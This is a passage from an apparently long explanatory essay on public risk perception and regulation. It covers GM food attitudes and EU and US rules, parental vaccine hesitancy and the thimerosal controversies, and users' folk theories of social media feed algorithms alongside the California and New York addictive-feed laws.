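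### The deficit model

Many scientists have preferred a simpler explanation, the deficit model, which holds that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it, so teaching them the science should make them more favourable.

*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) seems at first to confirm this. The researchers asked people in the United States, France and Germany how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them a true-or-false science quiz with statements such as "All plants and animals have DNA". They scored each answer from −3 to 3, giving more points for confident right answers than hesitant ones. The more extreme people's opposition, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood GM food. Among the strongest opponents, those who thought they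 understood it best tended to score lower.

This overconfidence is a problem for the deficit model's remedy, since people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to learn more about it. The study also did not teach participants anything, so it cannot show that knowledge would have changed their minds. Fernbach and colleagues found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change, which suggests that ignorance does not always explain why people reject what most scientists believe.

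Robinson (2019), in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, objected on behalf of the campaign group GMWatch that the study paints opponents as ignorant extremists. The study does have a measurement problem, because people rated their understanding of GM *food* but the quiz tested general science and genetics. Someone could do badly on the quiz and still know a good deal about seed patents, weedkillers or how regulators approve crops, and oppose GM food for reasons that learning more genetics would not address.

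Ignorance matters, but apparently not very much. In Gaskell and colleagues' data, a person who got all ten questions right on a biology quiz would be only about 0.2 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person who got none right. One step up the five-point benefit question went with a 0.26-point increase in support.

### Mad cow disease and the European moratorium

GM food reached Europe during a food safety crisis. British ministers had told the public for years that beef was safe despite an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996 they announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Later that year the first American GM soybeans arrived in European ports, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary soybeans.

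The same kinds of officials and experts vouched for the safety of both beef and GM food, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. The psychologist Lynn Frewer lists both BSE and GM food among the subjects that made the public cynical about how authorities manage food risks. In the 1999 survey, people who trusted government, industry and shops more were less likely to see risks in GM food. But BSE can't be the whole explanation, because more than a million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, four years before Austria found its first case of BSE.

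Under EU law at the time, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to one member country, and if other countries objected, the member governments voted. Approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. People call this moratorium "de facto" because no law created it. Meanwhile, supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products to keep customers.

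The EU adopted a stricter law on releasing GM organisms in 2001 and rules on labelling and tracing in 2003. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn after national governments had failed to agree. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban growing an approved GM crop without showing that it is dangerous, and most have done so in at least part of their territory.

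### Labels in the United States

American regulators decided in 1992 that GM food needed no special label because they considered it essentially the same as other food. Most consumers told pollsters they wanted a label, but people readily say yes to such questions. In January 2015, a survey run by the economist Jayson Lusk found that about 80 percent of Americans also supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, which is present in nearly all food. A 2012 California labelling measure led in early polls but lost by about three points after food and seed companies spent more than 40 million dollars opposing it.

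Scientific organisations, including the AAAS, opposed mandatory labels. Food Manufacturing's *How Labels Reduced Food Fears* (2018) describes the main worry as being that shoppers would read a label as a warning. Supporters replied that labels would give people a sense of control and make them more trusting. This argument would fit the psychometric studies, which linked dread to involuntary risks.

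Vermont provided a test. It was the only state to put mandatory labels into effect, and it did so for just 27 days in July 2016 before a federal law replaced its own. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used more than 7,800 survey responses to compare attitudes in Vermont with those in the whole country, before and after the labels appeared. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the national change from Vermont's:

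effect = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (US after − US before)

The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of anything that changed opinion everywhere, such as national news. The resulting estimate was that labelling had reduced opposition in Vermont by 19 percent.

Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) mentions a weakness in the comparison. Vermonters rated their support for or opposition to GM food, while the national survey asked people how concerned they were about it. The method also assumes that without labels, opinion in Vermont would have changed as it did elsewhere. Vermont had just been through a long political fight over labels, and opposition may have fallen simply because the campaigners had won. The study is good evidence that a plain label doesn't have to frighten people, but weaker evidence that labels would reduce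 opposition in another state or country.

Congress left the details of national labelling to the Department of Agriculture, whose rules became mandatory in 2022. Companies must now disclose "bioengineered" food, and may do so with a symbol or a code that shoppers scan.

### Gene editing and the EU law of 2026

Newer methods can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants produced by such gene editing fell under the existing GM rules. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026).

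The regulation divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that "could also occur naturally" or result from conventional breeding, within limits on the size and number of genetic changes. These plants are exempt from GM law. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and labels, and any EU country may ban their cultivation. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or poison insects also fall into category 2, however small the edits. GM crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the old law.

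The regulation's stated reasons for the legal test are that category 1 plants carry risks comparable to those of ordinary plants and that laboratories often can't tell the two apart, though the test itself sounds like the public's concern with naturalness. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, a rule that is harder to explain by risk. Lawmakers included it because they want to consider further whether gene editing is compatible with organic principles.

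Food made from category 1 plants will need no GM label in shops, so shoppers will not get the sense of control that may have helped in Vermont. Seed bags must carry a label so that farmers can choose, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). The European Commission says the new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants stay under the existing GM rules until then. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that there is still no equivalent route for farm animals or microorganisms.

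### Why the rules differed

Europeans did like GM food less. In the 1999 survey, 69 percent of Americans called it useful, compared with 46 percent of Europeans, and Gaskell and colleagues think this is one of the more important reasons for the difference in public opinion. The moratorium had already begun by then, so the European figure partly reflects several years of public argument. Many Americans opposed GM food too. In the figures from the 2019 talk, 53 percent of all Americans surveyed were absolute opponents, meaning they said they would ban GM food regardless of the consequences, compared with 73 percent of Germans and 85 percent of the French. The United States still has some of the most permissive GM food rules in the world.

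A more convincing explanation is that GM crops were easier to block in Europe. American regulators let the crops onto the market under existing laws, so opponents needed a new law to stop them, and they faced farmers and companies that were already making money from the crops. In Europe, companies needed the consent of national governments, so a handful of worried governments could stop approvals by withholding their votes. Few European farmers depended on the crops. Public opposition of similar intensity would therefore have had more effect in Europe.

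The 2026 law is also hard to attribute to a change in public feeling, because Inbar and colleagues found so much moral opposition in France and Germany. They asked about genetic engineering in general, and people may be more tolerant of edits that could have happened in nature. But governments also had new reasons to want the technology, including drought, pesticide reduction and competition from abroad. Agence Europe reported in *Inter-institutional compromise on new genomic techniques has obtained qualified majority* that when the governments settled the text in December 2025, nine of the 27 said they would vote against it or abstain, which was too few to block it.

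## Childhood vaccines and the fear of rare harms

When Slovic and his colleagues had lay people rank 30 hazards by risk in the 1970s, vaccinations came last or next to last. Yet vaccines have met organised resistance ever since Britain made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853. Opponents of vaccination have mostly wanted the government to leave them alone, whereas opponents of nuclear power and GM food wanted governments to restrict what others did. In 1898, British parents won the right to refuse vaccination for their children.

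A parent who refuses a vaccine is usually trying to avoid a very rare harm. The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes a severe allergic reaction about once in a million doses. Measles kills one to three of every 1,000 children who catch it.

### Omission bias

One explanation is omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to equal or smaller harm from acting. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested it with an imaginary flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some of the children who received it. Participants stated the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

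Someone who only wants the child to live should accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000, the death rate from the disease. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, recall that most people set their limit well below 9. The average limit in this group was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all. A parent who refuses a vaccine that would kill 6 in 10,000 leaves the child with a risk of death 4 in 10,000 higher than vaccination would.

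The reluctance shrank sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. It grew when they learned that some children were especially likely to die from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify those children. Ritov and Baron (2000), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, think the increase occurred because people dislike acting when they know a relevant fact is missing, even if nobody can find it out. They rule out the explanation that people assume their own child is in the vulnerable group.

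The bias also seems to be related to real decisions. Baron and Ritov cite a survey by Asch and colleagues in which it correlated with mothers' resistance to the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine. But only 103 people replied, and all of them subscribed to a magazine that had published articles for and against that vaccine.

Later experiments disagree about how common omission bias is. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, gave similar problems to 103 students and 192 other adults. When the vaccine and the disease were equally risky, a clear majority chose to vaccinate. They argue that the earlier questions made it look as if most people opposed vaccination. In their data, people chose the option they expected to regret less if it turned out badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

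In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) responded with new experiments that found the bias again. They conceded that some people have the opposite bias and prefer to act, and that people's judgments depend mostly on whether someone causes harm directly. They also argued that the bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority has it. That seems right for vaccines, because measles can spread when only 5 or 10 percent of children are unprotected.

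Patient Care Online describes a larger experiment by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, with 2,399 people. In the scenario, the flu carried a 10 percent risk of death and the vaccine 5 percent. Only 48 percent of those imagining themselves as the patient would take the vaccine, but 57 percent of those imagining themselves as parents would give it to a child. So people can be reluctant even when the vaccine halves the risk, but being responsible for a child does not necessarily make them more reluctant. The general bias also appeared in a replication with 313 people, which FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* records as successful, though that experiment was about blame for harming someone, not vaccines.

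Omission bias can't be the whole reason parents refuse real vaccines. The average reluctant participant in 1990 would have accepted a vaccine half as dangerous as the disease, and the MMR vaccine is far safer than that compared with catching measles. Most parents don't expect their child to catch it, however:

risk of not vaccinating = chance of catching the disease × chance of serious harm if the child catches it

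In a town where nearly everyone is vaccinated, an unvaccinated child's risk from the disease may be tiny, and a parent can reasonably believe this as long as the neighbours keep vaccinating. Other parents may refuse vaccination because they will accept no risk from a vaccine, or because they don't believe the official figures.

### What parents knew about immunity

In *Parents' vaccination comprehension and decisions* (2008), Downs, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff studied parents' beliefs about vaccines with the mental models interview that the Carnegie Mellon group had developed for radon. They drew the expert diagram with vaccine specialists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), then telephoned 30 parents of toddlers in Kansas City, Philadelphia and Eugene, Oregon, and asked how vaccines work and what could go wrong. All but one of the toddlers had received every recommended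 MMR shot.

In the expert diagram, a vaccine makes a child immune, and when enough children are immune, a disease can't spread easily, which also protects the unvaccinated (herd immunity). Sixteen of the parents said that vaccines stop disease but couldn't explain how, beyond perhaps a vague mention of immunity. The other 14 could describe the body learning to fight off a weak or dead germ. None of the parents used the term "herd immunity", and few explained that vaccination makes a disease less likely to spread. Parents more often said that vaccines can wipe a disease out, as happened with smallpox. A parent who doesn't know about herd immunity may see vaccination as a purely private choice, and so see a legal requirement to vaccinate as interference.

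Parents' beliefs about side effects were vague too. Seventeen thought vaccination carried risks, and their median estimate of the chance was 5 percent. That is far too high for a severe allergic reaction but not for a fever, so we can't conclude from the number alone that they were wrong. Twenty-three thought some children were more likely than others to react badly, and 13 of them thought a doctor could tell which ones. In Ritov and Baron's experiment, a similar hidden risk group made people more reluctant to vaccinate.

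The official MMR leaflet, which American doctors had to give to parents, covered the basic facts but didn't explain how vaccines produce immunity. A British campaign group's page against the combined vaccine covered many more topics and connected them into a story that included the bureaucracy behind vaccines. Downs and colleagues feared that such stories would easily sway parents who understood little about vaccines.

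Their results only partly support this fear. Parents who paid more attention to risks were, if anything, slightly more likely to understand how vaccines work. Nine of the 16 parents with the weakest understanding said they would look to a doctor or government agency for more information, compared with one of the 14 who understood more. With so few parents, these differences are only suggestive. Still, the parents who understood least were the most likely to say they would ask official sources, which fits poorly with the deficit model, as did much of the evidence on GM food. Because nearly all the parents had vaccinated their children, the interviews provide little evidence about why others refuse.

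### Purity and liberty

Parents who refuse may also have different values. In *Association of moral values with vaccine hesitancy*, Amin, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,007 American parents online about their attitudes to vaccines and about six kinds of moral concern. About 16 percent were highly hesitant and 11 percent were moderately hesitant.

Parents who put a high value on purity, which covers decency and a dislike of the unnatural, had about twice the odds of being highly hesitant about vaccines as parents who put a low value on it (odds ratio 2.15). Parents who valued liberty also had higher odds (2.19), while those who valued respect for authority had lower odds (0.43). Caring about harm made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that hesitant parents are simply more upset by suffering. Purity was the only one of these values associated with moderate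 hesitancy.

In a second survey, of 464 parents, those who valued purity were more likely to believe that vaccines contain poisons while diseases such as measles are natural. Those who valued liberty tended to see vaccine requirements as excessive government control, according to The Communication Initiative's *Association of Moral Values with Vaccine Hesitancy*. The link with liberty is partly built into the questions, because the researchers measured liberty partly by asking whether the government interferes too much in people's lives. Both surveys are correlational, so parents may have taken up these values after deciding against vaccines. *Moral foundations messaging to improve vaccine attitudes*, a randomised experiment in Argentina, found that a message about purity raised parents' trust in vaccines by only a third of a point on a ten-point scale. It found no detectable effect among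 parents whose children had missed vaccines, though the sample included few of them.

The purity result resembles the moral objection to GM food. The liberty result has less of a parallel in the earlier cases, and it concerns who requires vaccination more than what the vaccine contains.

### Whom people trust on the HPV vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes most cervical cancer. After an HPV vaccine went on sale in the United States in 2006, the CDC recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12, and its manufacturer, Merck, paid for a campaign to make states require it for school. Texas legislators overturned their governor's order to require it, and New Mexico's governor vetoed a similar bill. By 2009 only Virginia and the District of Columbia required it.

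The law professor Dan Kahan thought cultural cognition explained the fight. In this theory, people form beliefs about risk that fit their view of how society should work, partly by trusting experts who seem to share that view. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested the theory on 1,538 American adults. The researchers scored each person on two scales, one from egalitarian to hierarchical (in favour of traditional roles and ranks) and the other from communitarian to individualist. Participants then rated the vaccine's risks and benefits, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score from 1 to 4, where a higher score meant more risk and less benefit.

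Among people who saw no arguments, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians differed by only 0.16 points in how worried they were. A second group read a balanced pair of arguments for and against vaccinating all girls. Everyone became more worried, but hierarchical individualists did so far more, and the gap grew to 0.57 points.

The third group read the same two arguments, but each now came with a photograph of an invented professor and a list of his books. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another a book attacking sexism, racism and homophobia. Pretests had shown where people would place each professor on the two scales, so the researchers could measure how far he was from any participant:

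distance = √[(H₁ − H₂)² + (I₁ − I₂)²]

H₁ and I₁ are the participant's scores for hierarchy and individualism, and H₂ and I₂ are the professor's. The closer participants' scores were to those of the professor who opposed the vaccine, relative to the one who supported it, the riskier they thought the vaccine was. When each side heard the argument it was inclined to accept from its own kind of expert, the estimated gap between the sides was 0.83 points. When the experts swapped arguments, the gap fell to 0.16, too small to distinguish from chance.

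These gaps are estimates from a statistical model for people at particular points on the scales. Worldview and closeness to the experts together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in people's answers about the vaccine. The worldview pattern may not hold in other countries. In later Canadian research, more individualistic people were more likely to think the vaccine safe.

The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, contrasts HPV with hepatitis B, another sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. Most states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their requirements with little controversy, and more than 90 percent of children received it. Parents generally heard about that vaccine from their paediatrician, but they heard about the HPV vaccine from news coverage of a political fight in which the experts on each side visibly belonged to different cultural camps. The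 comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because doctors usually give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, when few parents would connect it with sex. Still, it suggests that Merck's push for a legal requirement helped create the opposition that defeated the requirement.

### The removal of thimerosal

Officials have sometimes tried to keep parents' trust by removing what worried them. Manufacturers had used thimerosal, a preservative that is about half mercury by weight, since the 1930s to stop germs from growing in multi-dose vials. A 1997 law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review mercury in food and drugs, so the agency asked vaccine makers how much mercury their vaccines contained.

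In *An Assessment of Thimerosal Use in Childhood Vaccines*, Ball, Ball and Pratt (2001) describe what the FDA found. By the age of six months a baby could have had three doses each of vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, against Hib (a cause of meningitis) and against hepatitis B. In micrograms of mercury, that came to

3 × 25 + 3 × 25 + 3 × 12.5 = 187.5

The Environmental Protection Agency's limit was 0.1 micrograms a day for each kilogram of body weight. For a baby who averages 5 kilograms over six months, that allows about 90 micrograms. The FDA's limit was four times higher and would have allowed about 360. Both limits were for methylmercury, the form of mercury found in fish. Thimerosal breaks down into ethylmercury, which scientists knew much less about at the time. They later found that it leaves the body faster. The review found no evidence of harm apart from local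 allergic reactions.

On 7 July 1999 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service issued a joint statement, *Thimerosal in Vaccines*. They said that there was no evidence of harm from thimerosal and that going without vaccines was much more dangerous. But because any possible risk was a concern, they wanted it removed as soon as possible. The Academy said this would "make safe vaccines even safer". Some of those involved also feared that parents would lose faith in vaccination if they learned that officials had known about the mercury and done nothing. By 2001 manufacturers had removed all or nearly all thimerosal from every routine childhood vaccine except some flu shots.

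The vaccine scientist Paul Offit has argued that the decision frightened people. Parents heard that a substance was harmless but had to be removed immediately, and many reasonably concluded that officials were hiding something. The statement also advised delaying the hepatitis B shot for newborns whose mothers were not infected. Some hospitals stopped giving the shot to any newborns, and a baby in Michigan whose mother was infected died of the disease. Thousands of families later sought government compensation for autism that they blamed on vaccines, and many of them blamed thimerosal. The paediatrician Neal Halsey, who had pressed for the removal, thought that officials could not defend exceeding a federal mercury limit when alternatives existed. Reassurance had also failed badly a few years earlier, when British ministers tried to reassure the public about beef.

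National vaccination rates stayed high after 1999, so the announcement did not cause parents to refuse vaccines in large numbers. Researchers cannot easily tell whether it reassured or alarmed parents overall, because the change happened nationwide at once and left no comparison group like the one available for Vermont's GM food labels. The removal clearly did not end suspicion of thimerosal. Large studies found no link with autism, and autism diagnoses in California kept rising after thimerosal was gone, but campaigners kept treating the removal as an admission of guilt.

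### Thimerosal in 2025 and 2026

One of those campaigners was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who in 2005 wrote a widely read article accusing health officials of covering up thimerosal's dangers. Twenty years later he was the US health secretary. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed new ones. Within weeks the new members voted, five to one with one abstention, to recommend only flu vaccines without thimerosal, and Kennedy approved the recommendation in July. There was no new evidence of harm. The immediate effect was small because only about one in twenty American flu shots still contained thimerosal.

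In early 2026 the United States also made its funding for Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, depend on a plan to phase out the preservative thimerosal. Thimerosal matters more in those countries because multi-dose vials are cheaper and easier to keep cold. In March a federal judge suspended the committee's votes and the appointments of most of its new members. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that by September the CDC had all but stopped making decisions on vaccines, even as the FDA approved a new flu shot that had tested well in older adults.

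In 1999, officials who supported vaccination removed thimerosal from vaccines to protect confidence in them. In 2025, a long-standing critic of the vaccine programme took much the same step, and many doctors saw it as a reason to trust the CDC less. The American Academy of Pediatrics began publishing vaccine advice that differed from the government's.

### Stricter rules and exemptions

People who distrust vaccines do not always want less regulation. Downs and colleagues recall that activists lobbied for a new kind of pertussis vaccine, which became standard although there was never strong evidence that the old one was risky. People who campaigned against thimerosal also wanted regulators to be tougher on manufacturers. Yet many of the same campaigners have fought school vaccine requirements and asked for exemptions.

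These demands are consistent because the government plays a different role in each case. When it tests vaccines or forces a company to change an ingredient, it protects the child from the hazard, and a worried parent wants it to do more. When it requires the shot, that parent sees the government as imposing the hazard and wants to be able to refuse. Involuntary exposure is one of the qualities that make up dread risk, and here the regulation makes the exposure involuntary.

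Other parents can see the same requirement as protection. After a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in December 2014, California abolished exemptions based on personal beliefs. Parents who campaigned for the law wanted the state to protect their children from unvaccinated classmates, while opponents feared the vaccine itself. Both groups were afraid for their children, so how worried a parent was would not have shown which side they were on.

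Distrust of officials can therefore increase or reduce the demand for rules. After mad cow disease, Europeans who doubted their regulators wanted stricter controls on GM food, because those controls would keep a company's product out of their food. This explanation comes from comparing campaigns, and none of the surveys described here asked the same parents about both kinds of rule. A poll that asked whether vaccines need "more regulation" would group parents who want tougher safety tests with those who want every schoolchild vaccinated.

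## What users believe about social media feeds

In the mid-2010s, many people who used Facebook every day did not know that software was choosing which of their friends' posts they saw. A social media feed is the stream of posts that appears when someone opens the app. The simplest kind is chronological, with the newest post at the top. Most large platforms now use an algorithm that ranks posts by how likely each user is to watch, read or react to them. The companies reveal little about how the algorithm works, so users form folk theories, which are informal ideas about how the feed behaves. Researchers have collected these theories since about 2015. Over the same period, two American states have passed laws based on one popular belief, that feeds are addictive.

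### Blaming friends for missing posts

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The group roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race and income. To avoid revealing that an algorithm existed, the researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something for all her friends to see, then asked whether the post would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5 percent) believed that Facebook showed them everything. If they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

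Participants then used FeedVis, which displayed everything their friends had posted beside the posts Facebook had shown them. Some discovered that they had been wrong about their friends. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and others believed that friends had hidden posts from them because they weren't close. None of these people could have wanted the algorithm regulated, because they didn't know it existed.

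Users who knew about Facebook's feed algorithm posted more and changed their settings more often than those who didn't, but they had not been members for noticeably longer. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the algorithm, probably because Facebook told them how many people each post had reached.

Nineteen participants were unhappy or angry about the missing posts, especially those from family and close friends. For many, the anger faded within the session. Twenty-one came to appreciate the algorithm, often after seeing how much trivia it had removed. When Eslami and colleagues wrote to the participants two to six months later, 24 of the 30 who replied were at least as satisfied with their feed as before. Twenty-one had begun trying to influence it, for example by changing settings or choosing more carefully what they "liked", and one had quit Facebook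 because she felt lied to. Most dealt with the problem themselves, but the researchers did not ask whether they also wanted regulation.

### Ten theories about one feed

A second paper from the project, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), reports ten folk theories about how Facebook chose posts. It also covers 40 users, probably the same ones, since the first paper mentions plans to describe their theories later.

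Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* lists all ten theories. The personal engagement theory was that people see more of the friends they interact with most. According to the global popularity theory, posts with many likes and comments reach more people. One user was sure that plain text reached more people than photos or videos, and another guessed that Facebook picked a fifth of each friend's posts at random. In the most ominous theory, which the researchers called the Eye of Providence, Facebook is all-seeing and impossible to understand. One man noticed very liberal posts in his feed and concluded that Facebook had worked out his politics.

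A folk theory can be wrong and still useful. Quartz describes a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of people who thought a thermostat works like a tap, with a higher setting letting more heat flow. They were wrong, but in some cases they used less energy than people with a more accurate theory.

Users who saw visible hints of how the feed worked ("seams") quickly developed theories and made plans based on them. But when asked how they would change what they saw, participants used only two of the ten theories, the personal engagement theory and the idea that Facebook's settings control the feed. Eight could think of nothing to try. One frustrated user said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

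Bucher (2016), who studied tweets and interviewed 25 Facebook users, uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people think about what algorithms are, how they work and what they should be. The term covers more than theories of ranking, and ideas about what an algorithm *should* be are closer to views on policy. Bucher also argues that these beliefs help shape the algorithm itself. For example, someone who thinks that liking a sister's posts will bring more of them might like every one. The algorithm uses those likes as a signal of interest and shows more of the sister's posts, so the belief becomes true.

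### The protest against Twitter's algorithm

In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ranked by an algorithm. Twitter did not make the change as described, but the rumour set off a protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, collected 102,827 English tweets from five days of the protest. They classified 10,050 by hand and trained software on those to classify the rest. Of the hand-classified tweets, 68 percent were negative and fewer than 1 percent were positive.

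Only 23 percent of those tweets contained any theory about the algorithm. The researchers called a theory operational if it included some idea of how the algorithm would choose posts, and abstract if it treated the algorithm as an outside force that would do something to the timeline but included no idea of how it would decide.

| Folk theory | What the algorithm would do | Share of tweets with a theory |
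|---|---|---|
| Generic (abstract) | Affect the timeline in some unspecified way | 33.5% |
| Opposition (abstract) | Replace chronological order | 30.7% |
| Comparison (abstract) | Work like another platform, such as Facebook | 4.9% |
| Popularity (operational) | Promote popular posts and accounts | 11.6% |
| Platform-directed (operational) | Show what Twitter wants people to see | 11.5% |
| Relevance (operational) | Show what it thinks the user wants | 7.8% |

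People with operational theories tended to make more specific complaints, such as that ranking would ruin live commentary on sports, while people with a generic theory were more often just angry. DeVito and colleagues suggest that knowing more about algorithms may help people object in ways that a company can act on. However, some of the correlation arises because the categories overlap. A tweet accusing Twitter of changing the timeline to make money almost has to include the theory that the algorithm will serve Twitter.

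The protest is better evidence that people can object strongly to an algorithm with hardly any idea of how it works. Nobody had used the new timeline yet. People valued the old one, and "algorithm" was their name for what threatened it. But tweets with a protest hashtag come mostly from people who are already upset, so they can't show how many Twitter users cared. The researchers sorted the reactions into 11 kinds, and none was a call for government action, since the protesters wanted Twitter to leave the timeline alone.

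### Where the theories come from

For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about the platform they posted to most. The interviewers wrote each factor a participant mentioned, such as likes or time of posting, on a card. Participants arranged the cards to show how they thought the platform determined who would see their posts. They then received cards with factors from earlier research and could revise the arrangement. If participants asked whether they were right, the interviewers said they didn't know.

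Users got some of their information from the platform, for instance by noticing which of their posts did well, and the rest from outside sources, including friends and the news. Most of their theories combined several sources, and some theories were much easier to change than others. So the press and other users can affect what even a daily user believes about a feed.

Platforms also change their algorithms without telling anyone, so a theory that works one month may fail the next. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks to see how they adapted. For someone who is out to friends but not to family, a wrong guess about who will see a post can be dangerous. DeVito notes that people often treat a change in the algorithm as an act of the whole company. This may make it easier for people to blame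 the company, even if they know nothing about ranking.

### Predicting a complex algorithm

Ordinary people can predict how complex feed algorithms rank posts, according to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,250 people saw political posts in the order chosen by one of 25 ranking algorithms, without being told how it worked. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be right about half the time.

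The researchers argue that people can predict an algorithm only if it uses a concept that is available (it comes easily to mind), compact (it is a single idea, not several bundled together) and aligned (the algorithm applies it much as the person would). Participants did best when all three conditions held, even if the algorithm used a large language model with billions of parameters. When any one condition failed, they did little better than chance, even with an algorithm that only counted certain words.

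A complex feed does not always give users a wrong mental model. Most commercial feeds are probably still hard to predict, because they combine likes, comments, viewing time and the age of a post into one score. Being able to predict a feed also doesn't mean knowing how it affects people. A teenager might correctly predict that an app will show her more videos about dieting without knowing whether they are bad for her.

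### What the studies leave out

The interview studies are small, and several took place around American universities, so they can't show how common a belief is. The 62.5 percent figure is also more than ten years old, and DeVito cites later work suggesting that people now know more about algorithms. In a larger study, *What's the Folk Theory?* (2017), French and Hancock collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They then grouped the metaphors into folk theories using factor analysis, the method behind the psychometric map of hazards.

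These researchers seldom asked about policy, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in regulation. They studied how people use feeds and how companies might design better ones. Pollsters have asked about rules but rarely about how people think a feed works. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, for example, 81 percent of American adults but only 46 percent of teenagers supported companies requiring a parent's consent before a minor could open a social media account. Without surveys that ask both kinds of question, nobody can say which beliefs about feeds, if any, lead people to want restrictions.

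### Laws against addictive feeds

None of the ten theories Facebook users held about the feed was that it is addictive. In the Twitter protest, the closest complaint was that the company was chasing money, and this made up 1.5 percent of reactions. Researchers mostly looked for ideas about how the feed selects posts, so they may have missed ideas about what it does to users. Campaigners, journalists and officials did more to spread the belief that feeds are addictive. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents that included research on Instagram and teenage girls, and in 2023 the US Surgeon General warned about social media and young people's mental health.

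California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) in September 2024. Legislators cited the Surgeon General's warning and a finding that more than a third of teenagers use social media "constantly". State Attorney General Rob Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025) that companies design their platforms to keep children "glued" to them. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, told Newsday that addictive features were causing high rates of anxiety and depression among young people.

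California law defines an addictive feed, with some exceptions, as any feed that selects or ranks users' posts using information about the user or the user's device. This definition has little to do with addiction, since it excludes an endless chronological feed of accounts that a teenager has chosen to follow, however many hours the teenager spends on it. Platforms need a parent's consent to give an addictive feed to anyone they know is a minor, and they must let parents limit the time a child spends on one, with a default of an hour a day. From 1 January 2027, platforms will have to check users' ages under rules that the state proposed in May 2026.

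New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, is similar. Without a parent's consent, users under 18 will see only posts from accounts they have chosen, in a fixed order such as newest first. The state published its final rules on 28 July 2026, and according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026), the law takes effect on 25 January 2027. Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act* puts the maximum penalty at $5,000 per violation.

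Technology companies have fought California's law as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a request by NetChoice, the companies' trade group, to block the law's feed rules. The court said it would have to look at each feed separately, because some feeds may express a platform's own message while others reflect users' preferences back to them. The constitutional question therefore depends partly on how a feed chooses posts, which is also the subject of many folk theories.

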